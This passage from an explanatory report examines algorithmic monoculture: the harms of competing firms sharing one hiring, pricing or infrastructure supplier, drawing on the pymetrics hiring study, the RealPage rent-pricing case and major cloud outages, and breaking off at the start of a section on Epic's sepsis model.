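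The proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a firm's own staff. If a rival uses the algorithm, the firm prefers its own staff, because it wants an independent opinion. The algorithm is then improved until the firm facing that rival has no preference between the two. At that point, when both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would by using its own staff against a rival with the algorithm. But a firm using its own staff does better if its rival doesn't use the algorithm, so both firms would be better off if neither had it. A tiny further improvement gives both firms a definite reason to adopt the algorithm but is too small to make up for the loss.

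A large enough improvement makes up for the harm of sharing. In the example, both firms do better sharing the algorithm than using their own staff once it ranks Anna last less than 12 percent of the time. The danger is therefore greatest when the shared system is only somewhat better than what firms already have.

### How large can the loss be?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the two firms' hires are about 4 percent less valuable than if both had used their own staff to assess candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

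Jon Kleinberg's earlier paper left open how bad the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), answers this for any number of firms and rankings. It shows that the best total value the firms could achieve is at most twice what they get when each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best. This holds as long as no candidate has a negative value and every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

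The proof compares the people the firms hire with those they would hire under the best arrangement. If firms choosing for themselves hire people worth at least half of the best total, the bound holds. If not, more than half of that total lies in candidates who would still be available to the firms that would hire them under the best arrangement. Those firms could do better by switching to the ranking they would use under that arrangement, which contradicts the assumption that each firm had made its best choice.

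Kleinberg and colleagues call this result "rather reassuring". Their bound rules out a collapse, but firms can still lose up to half the possible value. In an example that comes close to that loss, there are two excellent candidates and many useless ones, and every firm picks an algorithm that always finds the best candidate and ranks everyone else at random. The guarantee also weakens if rankings are biased. If the right order is only 80 percent as likely as the wrong one for some pairs of candidates, the bound rises from a factor of 2 to about 2.6. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

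Hedden and Raghavan take the bound as evidence that market forces limit the problem, since a firm that looks for information its competitors lack can find good candidates they have overlooked. That seems plausible for a large employer with its own recruiters. It seems less plausible for a firm whose screening tool came inside software it bought for another purpose, because a firm can't deliberately differ from its competitors if neither it nor they know which model they use.

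AI agents may also be bad at giving different answers from each other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from their partner. People gave the same answer as another person 4 percent of the time, while models matched another copy of themselves 27 percent of the time. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure answer as their copy. Making their answers more random helped, but they still did worse than people.

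### Many firms, each with its own opinion

Ballestero and colleagues describe a case where half of all applicants are highly productive and two firms together have jobs for half of the applicants. If both firms judge applicants by the same imperfect signal, 69 percent of the people they hire are highly productive. If one firm reads CVs and the other reads equally informative cover letters, the figure is 73 percent. The advantage of separate opinions can become much larger with more firms.

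Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study what happens as the number of firms grows very large. Each applicant has a true value *v*, and a firm sees *v* + *X*, where *X* is a random error. A firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants with several offers take the one they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills every job. With one shared algorithm, an applicant gets a job if:

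*v* + *X* > cutoff

With *m* separate assessments, one good score is enough:

*v* + (the largest of *X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₘ) > cutoff

Judging people by their luckiest score does little to reward luck when there are many firms, because nearly everybody gets lucky somewhere, and by about the same amount. If errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a single error has a standard deviation of 0.29, while the largest of 25 errors is usually close to 0.46 and has a standard deviation of only 0.04. Every applicant therefore gets nearly the same boost, the cutoff rises to match, and the people who clear it are almost exactly those with the highest true values. Peng and Garg prove that selection approaches perfection as the number of firms goes to infinity, even though no firm gets better at judging applicants or shares its judgments with another. With a shared algorithm, the errors are as damaging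 with a thousand firms as with two.

Applicants as a group do better under the shared algorithm. Anyone whose single score clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job. With separate assessments, many get only one or two offers and have to settle for a firm they like less. The same number of people find work either way, but under the shared algorithm some excellent applicants get no job because of one unlucky score. An applicant could reasonably prefer either arrangement, depending on how they weigh getting their favourite job against the risk of getting none.

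The shared algorithm also gives less of an advantage to people who can afford many applications. When firms assess applicants separately, each extra application is another chance of a lucky score. A shared algorithm gives the same score every time, so applying to 25 firms does not make a person more likely to get a job than applying to five. In US college admissions, students who submitted 15 or more applications through the Common Application in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

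The proof assumes that firms are the same size and agree on who is a good applicant, that applicants' preferences between firms are random, and that errors at different firms are independent. It also assumes that errors are "light-tailed", meaning roughly that extreme errors are very rare. Peng and Garg relaxed some of these assumptions in a test with data on 13,593 people in Texas. They trained simple models to predict, from two facts about a person, whether their income was above a threshold, and treated people with high incomes as the good applicants. Five imaginary firms then hired 1,000 people each.

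In 47 of 50 trials with data from Texas, five firms with five different models chose better than they would have if all had shared any one of the five. With data from California, this was true in only 19 of 50 trials, although the separate models beat the average shared model in 44. For applicants, however, a shared model led to jobs they liked better in all 50 Texas trials.

### When separate opinions stop helping

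Peng and Garg suspect that the errors in California may not have been light-tailed. In a follow-up, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), they prove that the result reverses when errors are long-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not so rare. As the number of firms grows, firms that assess people separately end up choosing among them at random.

Suppose one assessment in a hundred mistakenly gives the applicant a perfect score, however weak they are. With one shared assessment, 1 percent of applicants benefit from the mistake. With 100 separate assessments, 63 percent of applicants get at least one undeserved perfect score (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and there may be no jobs left for anyone else. This happens because a person's best score determines how they fare in the market. Someone who could see all 100 scores would take the average, and a single mistake would hardly matter.

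A buyer would therefore need to know what kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many, and an average accuracy figure doesn't show the kind. The case for variety is strong if AI screening tools are usually a little too generous or a little too harsh, but variety could make hiring worse if the tools are usually right and occasionally rate a hopeless applicant as outstanding.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that separate opinions are ever fully independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with a foreign accent, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. If 25 firms all undervalue the same accent, a candidate with that accent does not get 25 independent chances.

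Their other objection is that a shared system can also combine many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all the separate assessments hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own, and both did better than firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm. If 25 assessments have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. But somebody has to pay for all 25 assessments and collect them in one place. A vendor with many clients is best placed to do this, but it usually saves money by building one model and selling it many times.

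Sharing one system can keep a group from learning which option is better, which is the objection to sharing that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling. Suppose hospitals can choose between two treatments, and the better one happens to do badly in its first few cases. If every hospital follows a single recommendation based on those cases, they may all abandon the treatment and never find out they were wrong. If the chance of this is 20 percent, and five groups of hospitals instead each learn only from their own patients, the chance that all five abandon the better treatment is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often.

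A shared system could avoid this mistake by trying the less favoured option now and then. Large online platforms already do this. Users who ignore the recommendation also help, which is a reason to let staff overrule a shared tool.

### Who pays for the common risk?

When a deployer moves to a popular system, it gets the benefit of better reliability, but much of the added risk of a mass failure falls on others. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. In the example of the thousand deployers, suppose that *m* of them use the shared system with the 1 percent risk, while the rest keep their separate systems with a 2 percent risk. If harm grows with the square of the number that fail, the expected harm is about:

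420 − 0.42 × *m* + 0.01 × *m*²

The group's expected harm is lowest when 21 deployers share the system. Each of the first 21 to switch reduces expected harm, because that deployer becomes less likely to fail and few others would fail with it. Every later switch increases expected harm. The thousandth adds almost 20 units, where one unit is the harm from a single failure on its own.

Switching always cuts a buyer's own risk of failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, so a buyer that considers only its own failures has the same reason to switch however many others have already switched. If one unit is £10,000, the thousandth buyer saves an average of £100 a year but adds about £196,000 to the group's expected harm, which the price of the software doesn't reflect.

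Some buyers would suffer part of that harm themselves. A bank that needs outside engineers after an outage will wait longer if every other bank needs them too, which gives it a reason to prefer a less popular supplier. But patients with no other hospital to go to have no say in which software their hospital buys. Job applicants have no say in what employers buy either, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) observes that their results at different employers become linked when those employers depend on one vendor.

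Buyers may not know how large the common risk is. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when a whole sector builds on a few outside models, individual firms can't see the shared dependency from their own position or reduce it with their own controls. Insurers could in principle price this risk, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that they can't easily price losses that strike many customers at once.

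In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a group of AI agents that share a foundation model and can spread an attack to one another. In their model, each firm spends less on prevention than would be best for the group, and the shortfall is proportional to how far a problem at that firm could spread. They recommend limiting dependence on any one foundation model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk. This conclusion relies on their assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. It would be less persuasive for the insurer's claims tool, where a person can catch a wrong refusal before the letter goes out. Their figures are also illustrative, not estimates from real deployments.

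A consultancy can add to the common risk without giving any client bad advice. If the shared system really is more reliable, recommending it is right for each of a hundred clients, and none of them pays the consultancy to consider the other ninety-nine. The vendor knows better than the consultancy how many customers would fail together. But it earns more from every new customer, and unless it has to pay for the harm when they all fail, it has little reason to limit how many it takes on.

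## What happens when competing firms buy decisions from the same vendor?

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and three colleagues, covers 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, to screen people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The data include almost 4.2 million applications from nearly 3.4 million people. Pymetrics rejected the same people more often than it would have if each decision had been independent, but it is less clear how much of this happened because the employers shared a vendor.

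Competing sellers that get their prices from one vendor may also stop competing with each other. The US government accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords across the country, of reducing competition in this way.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

Employers sent applicants to pymetrics's platform to play 12 or 16 short online games. The games measured traits such as planning ability, altruism and processing speed, and 12 of them were the same for every position. Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them if they applied within 330 days for another position that used its platform. Someone who played badly once, perhaps because of a poor internet connection, could therefore be judged on the same results in every application that went through pymetrics for most of a year.

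For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played the games like the client's current staff, which is not quite the same as being good at the job.

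On average, 41.8 percent of applications fell below the cut-off. The researchers count these as rejections, although the employers made the final decisions and could use the scores in different ways. Counting them as rejections seems reasonable for most positions, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all.

Pymetrics trained most of its 555 models for one client each, but 42 served more than one employer. Anyone who applied within 330 days to two employers that used the same model got the same score twice. In Hedden and Raghavan's example, the runner-up on a shared ranking still found a job. That can't happen under a fixed cut-off, because a score of 0.4 is too low no matter how many competitors have found work. But very few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so these 42 models explain little of the repeated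 rejection.

### Rejected everywhere

About 84 percent of applicants used pymetrics only once, so the evidence on repeated rejection comes from the other 534,000. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with 4 percent (only about 21 people) of the 522 who applied to ten.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance even if every decision were independent. The probability of this is the product of the rejection rates, as in the homogenization ratio described earlier. The researchers calculated it for each applicant, using the positions that person had applied to, and took the average as their baseline.

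If every position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all four (0.418⁴), and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would have been rejected by all ten. The researchers' baseline differs somewhat because some positions were more selective than others. The actual rate of systemic rejection exceeded their baseline for every number of applications they examined, by far more than chance could explain.

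These people may have applied for jobs that didn't suit them. The researchers could test this because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so it can score people for jobs they never applied for. Pymetrics ran 495 models on the results of 939 randomly chosen applicants, and even the least successful applicant passed 52.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also tested a more realistic set of models for each person. They took the models the person had actually faced and added every model that had at least one applicant in common with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. When they picked models at random from each person's set, it took 25 before fewer than 0.1 percent of people failed them all, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

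Only 19 people in the real data had submitted 20 or more applications through pymetrics, though many had probably applied elsewhere too. Some people would fail every model even after 25 applications. The person who passed 52 of the 495 models would have about a 6 percent chance of failing all 25 if they were chosen at random. Passing also meant only that a recruiter might read the application.

### Did the shared vendor cause the repeated rejections?

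People differ in ways that matter to most employers, so some will do badly wherever they apply. Suppose that each employer screens applicants by its own methods, with no shared vendor. If 12 percent of applicants fail 90 percent of their screenings and the rest fail 35 percent, the overall failure rate is about 42 percent, as at pymetrics. About 9 percent of applicants who go through four screenings will then fail them all (0.12 × 0.9⁴ + 0.88 × 0.35⁴), as will about 4 percent of those who go through ten. The inputs are invented, but the results nearly match the real ones, so the shared vendor may not be the cause of the excess over the baseline.

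The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work. Their main evidence that pymetrics made a difference is a comparison with an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The researchers treated applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, gender and several other characteristics. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9 percent heard back from nobody, compared with the 33.3 percent expected if companies had decided independently. With ten applications, the figures were 3.2 and 6.4 percent. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

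This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from characteristics such as race and gender, whose effects they wanted to isolate. Their invented applicants therefore lacked the lasting differences in ability that make real people do consistently well or badly. If everyone in the example above had the same 42 percent chance of failing each screening, there would be no excess to explain. Each invented applicant was also a set of different résumés under one name, whereas pymetrics judged a real person repeatedly on the same game results.

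The experiment suggests that the 108 companies had no strong shared reaction to particular names or characteristics. If they had all used an algorithm with such a reaction, the same invented people would probably have failed repeatedly. But the experiment can't show how often real applicants would fail at companies that each screen differently.

There is still good reason to think that pymetrics caused some of the repeated rejection. Two employers that ran their own tests would give an applicant two chances to play well, while pymetrics gave one, so bad luck in that attempt counted against the applicant with every employer that used pymetrics. The size of the effect depends on how much people's results change from one attempt to the next, which the study did not measure.

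Applicants who played the games again after 330 days could provide a good test of whether reusing game results makes outcomes more alike. Among people with two applications, researchers could compare those whose applications used the same results with those whose applications used different ones. If outcomes were much more alike in the first group, reuse would be an important cause. Pymetrics's records include the application dates and game results, but the researchers' access ended on 31 December 2025, and their agreement required them to delete the data.

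That test would separate luck from lasting traits, but it wouldn't show whether those traits mattered for the job. To find out, employers could interview a random sample of the people pymetrics had not recommended and follow those they hired. If these recruits did as well as the recommended ones, pymetrics had been repeating a mistake. Researchers could also check how the same applicants fared at employers that used another vendor or none. If people who failed at every employer using pymetrics did about as well as other applicants at these employers, pymetrics would be the likely cause of their failures.

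These results may not apply to other vendors. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note that new hiring tools use language models and agents. A tool that reads CVs doesn't need to store old game results, but it will receive much the same CV each time a particular person applies. Some vendors also have many more large clients. In May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from the vendor HireVue.

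### How pooled figures hide adverse impact

The researchers didn't need to know how good the applicants were to measure adverse impact, which in US employment guidelines means that a hiring procedure selects a substantially smaller share of one group than of another. The usual measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (share of the group selected) ÷ (share of the most-selected group selected)

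Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 between two selection rates is a warning sign. The researchers also required the gap between the rates to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, so that it was unlikely to be due to chance.

An invented vendor that screens applicants for two jobs shows how pooling can hide a problem.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
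|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Sales job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.83 |

The analyst job clearly fails the test, because its gap of 20 percentage points is four times the standard error of 5 points. But the vendor passes if it pools the two jobs, even though equal treatment in the sales job doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to be an analyst.

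Much the same happened at pymetrics. Across all positions, it recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who stated their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
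| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

HR Dive calls the figures in the bottom row the "shortfall". The shortfall is larger for Asian applicants because there were many more of them. Adverse impact by gender was rare. It appeared against women in 1.75 percent of positions and against men in 0.1 percent.

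When hundreds of positions are tested, some will show adverse impact by chance, so the researchers used a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the positions they flagged. Without it, 17.6 percent of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

A bigger difficulty is that only 40 percent of applicants stated their race. The researchers think they undercounted the people affected, because they missed those who didn't answer and left out positions with too few answers. They are probably right, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race tend to get different scores from those who don't.

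Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed this for seven models. Perhaps job applicants differed from the people whose results pymetrics had used to check the model. An employer would have found this out only by testing the model on its own applicants. Pooled audits like pymetrics's don't reveal such differences, and official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law appears to allow vendors to pool data from several employers.

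Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The study also can't show whether pymetrics was more or less biased than the methods these employers used before.

### Rents set with rivals' data

Employers usually lose when a shared tool makes them all overlook the same good candidate, but sellers can gain when a shared tool makes them all charge too much, because customers can't find a lower price elsewhere.

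RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, took data on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords' property management systems. A competitor could normally see a building's advertised rents but not most of this information.

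RealPage used the data to train models that predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew a lease. It also used competing landlords' private data every time it recommended a rent for a particular building. A landlord who doesn't know how full the building across the street is may cut the rent to avoid empty apartments, but has less reason to do so if the recommendation already accounts for that building's occupancy.

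The government also objected to rules, called "guardrails", that overrode the model's normal recommendations. The software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data. If the floor was $1,800 and the ceiling $2,200, it would never recommend less than $1,800 but could recommend more than $2,200. RealPage also hosted meetings where, according to the government, competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and private data. RealPage and the landlords allegedly described the software's effect with a version of "a rising tide lifts all boats".

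### How much did the software raise rents?

According to ProPublica, prosecutors said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting RealPage's software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months. This is one customer's account to RealPage, and it is a poor guide to the software's effect. If rents in similar buildings nearby rose by 20 percent over the same months, the software might account for only about 5 of the 25 points. Prosecutors also had reason to choose a striking example.

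A better estimate would compare rent changes in buildings whose landlords adopted the software with changes over the same period in similar buildings whose landlords did not. This would still combine the effect of better forecasts with the effect of competitors using the same software. Better forecasts alone might lead a landlord to raise rents in a busy market and cut them sooner in a quiet one.

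Researchers could separate coordination from better forecasting by checking whether a building's rents rise further as more of its competitors adopt the same software. Better forecasts alone shouldn't cause much of that further rise. If landlords without the software also follow their neighbours' increases, simply comparing users with non-users would understate the software's effect on rents.

### What the settlements require

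The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. They accused RealPage and the landlords of unlawfully sharing sensitive information and of agreeing to use software that aligned their prices. They also accused RealPage of using its store of landlords' data to monopolise the market for such software. In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement.

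| What the government objected to | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Rivals' private data in each recommendation | No such data, with narrow exceptions |
| Models trained on rivals' recent data | Data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Models that pick up local conditions from private data | Nothing more local than a state for existing models, or than the whole country for new ones |
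| A firm price floor with a flexible ceiling | Equal flexibility in both directions, within limits that each landlord sets |
| Features that accept recommended rents automatically | Each landlord chooses its own settings |
| Discussions of pricing at RealPage's meetings | No discussion of pricing strategies or of trends based on private data |

One exception in the terms lets a building with less than two years of records borrow data from a similar building, but if that building has a different owner, it must be in another metropolitan area. Two owners in the same area can't borrow the same data, because this could push their rents in the same direction.

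The settlement also bars RealPage from paying or pressuring landlords to accept its recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. It includes no fine and no admission of wrongdoing, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2025). RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them. The government received eight public comments and stood by the settlement in the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). A group of states is still suing RealPage. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ends their case.

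Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The amount is what both sides would accept to avoid a trial, not an estimate of how much renters overpaid.

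Landlords can also pool data without RealPage. Willow Bridge, one of the six companies added to the government's case, manages more than 240,000 apartments for many owners. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that a settlement proposed in July would bar Willow Bridge from combining those owners' data in its own pricing software. Otherwise, competing owners could benefit from each other's private information by hiring the same manager. A consultancy that advised several competitors on prices could create the same problem with a spreadsheet.

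### Pricing models that make the same mistakes

Prices can rise even if nobody shares private data. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide which customers get a discount. The algorithms are sometimes wrong, and the effect on prices depends partly on whether they are wrong about the same customers.

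Suppose each sale earns £30 at full price or £10 at a discount. Of every 100 customers, 75 are willing to pay full price and 25 will buy only at a discount. Each firm's algorithm classifies 80 percent of customers correctly. If only one firm offers a discount, 10 percent of the customers willing to pay full price still do, perhaps because they didn't check both firms. The other 90 percent take the discount.

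| Per 100 customers | Separate algorithms, 80% accurate | Same algorithm, 80% accurate | Same algorithm, 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who pay full price | 50 | 60 | 56 |
| Customers who can't afford to buy | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The firms' combined profit | £2,000 | £2,150 | £2,060 |

If two firms use separate algorithms, there is a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one mistakenly offers a discount to a customer who could pay full price. If they use the same algorithm, the chance is 20 percent. Sharing an algorithm also hurts customers who need a discount, because the chance that both firms fail to offer one, leaving them with nowhere else to go, rises from 4 percent (0.2²) to 20 percent.

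Jo and colleagues prove that, with accuracy and everything else held constant, customers are always worse off when the algorithms' errors are more alike, as long as both firms follow their algorithms. The firms don't always gain. They prefer similar errors if the share of full-price customers who would pay the higher of two prices is below:

(*R* × *θ* − 1) ÷ (2 × *θ* × (*R* − 1))

*R* is the profit at full price divided by the profit at a discount, and *θ* is the share of customers who could pay full price. In the example, *R* is 3 and *θ* is 0.75, so the threshold is about 42 percent, well above the 10 percent assumed. When customers compare prices carefully, a firm that charges more than its rival loses most of its sales, so charging the same price is safer for both. A firm with a high price loses little if customers hardly compare prices, and a firm that offers a discount would rather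 its rival did not offer one too.

In the right-hand column, the firms earn more from a shared algorithm that is right 75 percent of the time than from separate ones that are right 80 percent of the time. Once both use the shared algorithm, neither has a reason to switch back alone, because its profit would drop from about £1,030 to £965. But they may never both adopt it, because if they start with separate algorithms, the first to switch loses about £24 until the other follows.

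Jo and colleagues also tested the idea with US census data from California. Two imaginary firms used people's characteristics to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for willingness to pay. Each firm could choose a random forest, which was more accurate, or logistic regression, a simpler method that produced more similar errors when both firms used it. When the full price was much more profitable than the discount and customers were sensitive to price, both firms earned more with logistic regression.

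The experiment used real data about people but invented prices, so it shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common. The main model has only two firms, and each knows how accurate the other's algorithm is. The model applies only loosely to rents, because a landlord usually sets a price for an apartment before knowing who will apply.

### Similar errors and coordinated conduct

Two landlords might charge the same excessive rent by mistake. Suppose each buys the most accurate forecasting tool on the market, which uses only public data, and it overestimates next year's demand. Both ask too much, but each has good reason to cut the rent when apartments stay empty. Suppose instead that both give the vendor private data and follow its recommendations because they expect their competitors to do the same. Rents can then stay high for much longer, because neither expects the other to charge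 less.

Jo and colleagues explain that US law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, whatever the effects, but generally allows them to charge similar prices without an agreement. Courts therefore look for signs of an agreement, called "plus factors", such as evidence that a firm acted against its own interests. Jo and colleagues suggest that choosing a less accurate algorithm to match a competitor could be a plus factor. Choosing the best algorithm available would not normally be suspicious, even if a competitor had already chosen it.

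The direction of a pricing tool's errors can help show whether it is forecasting rents or coordinating them. Forecasting mistakes should make the recommended rent too low about as often as too high, whereas a firm minimum with a flexible maximum pushes rents only upwards. It also helps to know whether a landlord would still want the tool if no competitor used it, because a good forecast is useful to a single landlord, while a promise that everyone's rents will rise together is useful only if others join in.

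The RealPage settlement deals mainly with coordination. It removes rivals' current data from the recommendations and makes the price limits symmetrical. But RealPage can still train a model on old data from many landlords and sell it to all of them, so their rents could be too high in the same places at the same time. Willow Bridge cannot agree with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product, but each can choose the same one independently, provided it meets the settlement's terms.

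If the result from Jo and colleagues carries over to rents, tenants could still pay more than they would if landlords used separate models, even if nobody breaks the terms. Nobody yet knows whether models trained on old data without local detail make similar enough errors for this to matter. The Justice Department could find out, because RealPage must let it inspect the company's data and code.

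## Do organisations with the same AI suppliers fail together?

Records of outages and breaches clearly show that organisations sharing a supplier stop work together when its service goes down. So far the causes have been ordinary software faults, power cuts and stolen credentials. The evidence that AI makes the same wrong judgement in many places comes mainly from one widely used hospital model and from tests of language models. Researchers have measured how alike language models' errors are, but nobody has published such a measurement for rival landlords' pricing models.

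### When a shared service stops

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that its customers run on Windows computers to detect attacks. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed the computer, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

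Some customers had set the software to delay installing new versions. The delay applied to the program but not to the frequent updates of its detection data, so these customers got the faulty file along with everyone else. The fault did not involve AI, but a customer who has pinned a model version could still receive a new content filter in the same way.

Large cloud outages since then have had equally ordinary causes. The first two rows of this table are based on the companies' own accounts, and the other three on Haranas (2026), *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.

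| Outage | Length | Who lost service | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | About 15 hours | Thousands of websites and apps | Fault in the system that keeps internet addresses up to date |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 6 hours | Many websites, including ChatGPT and Claude | Oversized file for a bot detector |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 6 hours | Customers that bring their own internet addresses | Clean-up job that removed addresses still in use |
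| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | About 6 hours | Banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses | Cable fault, then a misconfigured power controller |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | About a day | Governments, police, schools and businesses worldwide | Hidden software bug |

The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 came closest to having an AI cause. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, uses a machine-learning model to tell people from bots. A file listing the model's inputs grew too large for Cloudflare's software to load, and the software crashed. The model itself made no error. A business that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could still have lost access to both that day, because both relied on Cloudflare.

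AI services also have their own outages. ChatGPT partly failed for more than ten hours in June 2025 after a routine update cut servers off from the network. Haranas lists several outages of Claude in August 2026 and one of Google's Gemini. A customer that could switch to another developer would probably have kept working through these outages.

The Microsoft bug had no effect until several ordinary conditions coincided. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a Windows configuration used by Exchange Online, its email service. Servers stopped responding when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Without the bug, the servers would have handled the load. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) adds that the bug dated from July and that safeguards meant to contain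 regional problems failed. A test on a quieter day would probably have missed the bug.

Microsoft's Copilot assistant went down with the other services. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused the outage (Associated Press, 2026, *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage*). *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail* (Rijo, 2026) reports that email traffic ran 85 percent below normal for nearly 18 hours, then 19 percent above normal as queued messages arrived, so much of the mail was delayed rather than lost. The outage also disrupted work that could not wait. British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people to phone about anything urgent, and pharmacies warned of prescription delays (Chan, 2026, *Microsoft struggles to restore email and other services in a global outage*).

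The police had the telephone as a backup that didn't depend on Microsoft. There seem to be no figures on how many other organisations had a working backup. Backup systems can also cause outages. The day after Microsoft's outage began, more than 10,000 companies lost access to Workday's payroll and personnel software because of an unintended connection between Workday's disaster recovery system and its live databases.

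Kerravala counts six major outages in those six days, including ones at US air traffic control and JPMorgan Chase, and knows of no link between them. A cluster of outages is therefore weak evidence that the organisations share a supplier.

### When a supplier holds the keys

Drift is an AI chat product from the US company Salesloft. It chats with visitors on a business's website and passes their details to the business's customer database, which is often on Salesforce. To do this, Drift stores a digital token for each business that gives access to the database without a password. In August 2025 attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from the businesses' Salesforce accounts over about ten days. Google's threat researchers investigated and thought the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler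 were among those that lost data.

Even companies that sell security could thus lose data through a chat window on their website. Okta, which sells login software, used the same product but did not lose data. It reported that attackers had tried a Drift token on its account and failed, because it had changed a setting so that the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

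AI was incidental to this breach, since the thieves could have done the same to any product that held such tokens. But AI may make similar thefts more damaging. An agent that sends messages and makes payments needs wider permissions than a chatbot that records sales enquiries, and whoever steals the agent's token gets those permissions.

### One sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic sepsis model is a better test of shared judgement because the fault was in the AI itself. Epic supplied its hospital customers with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

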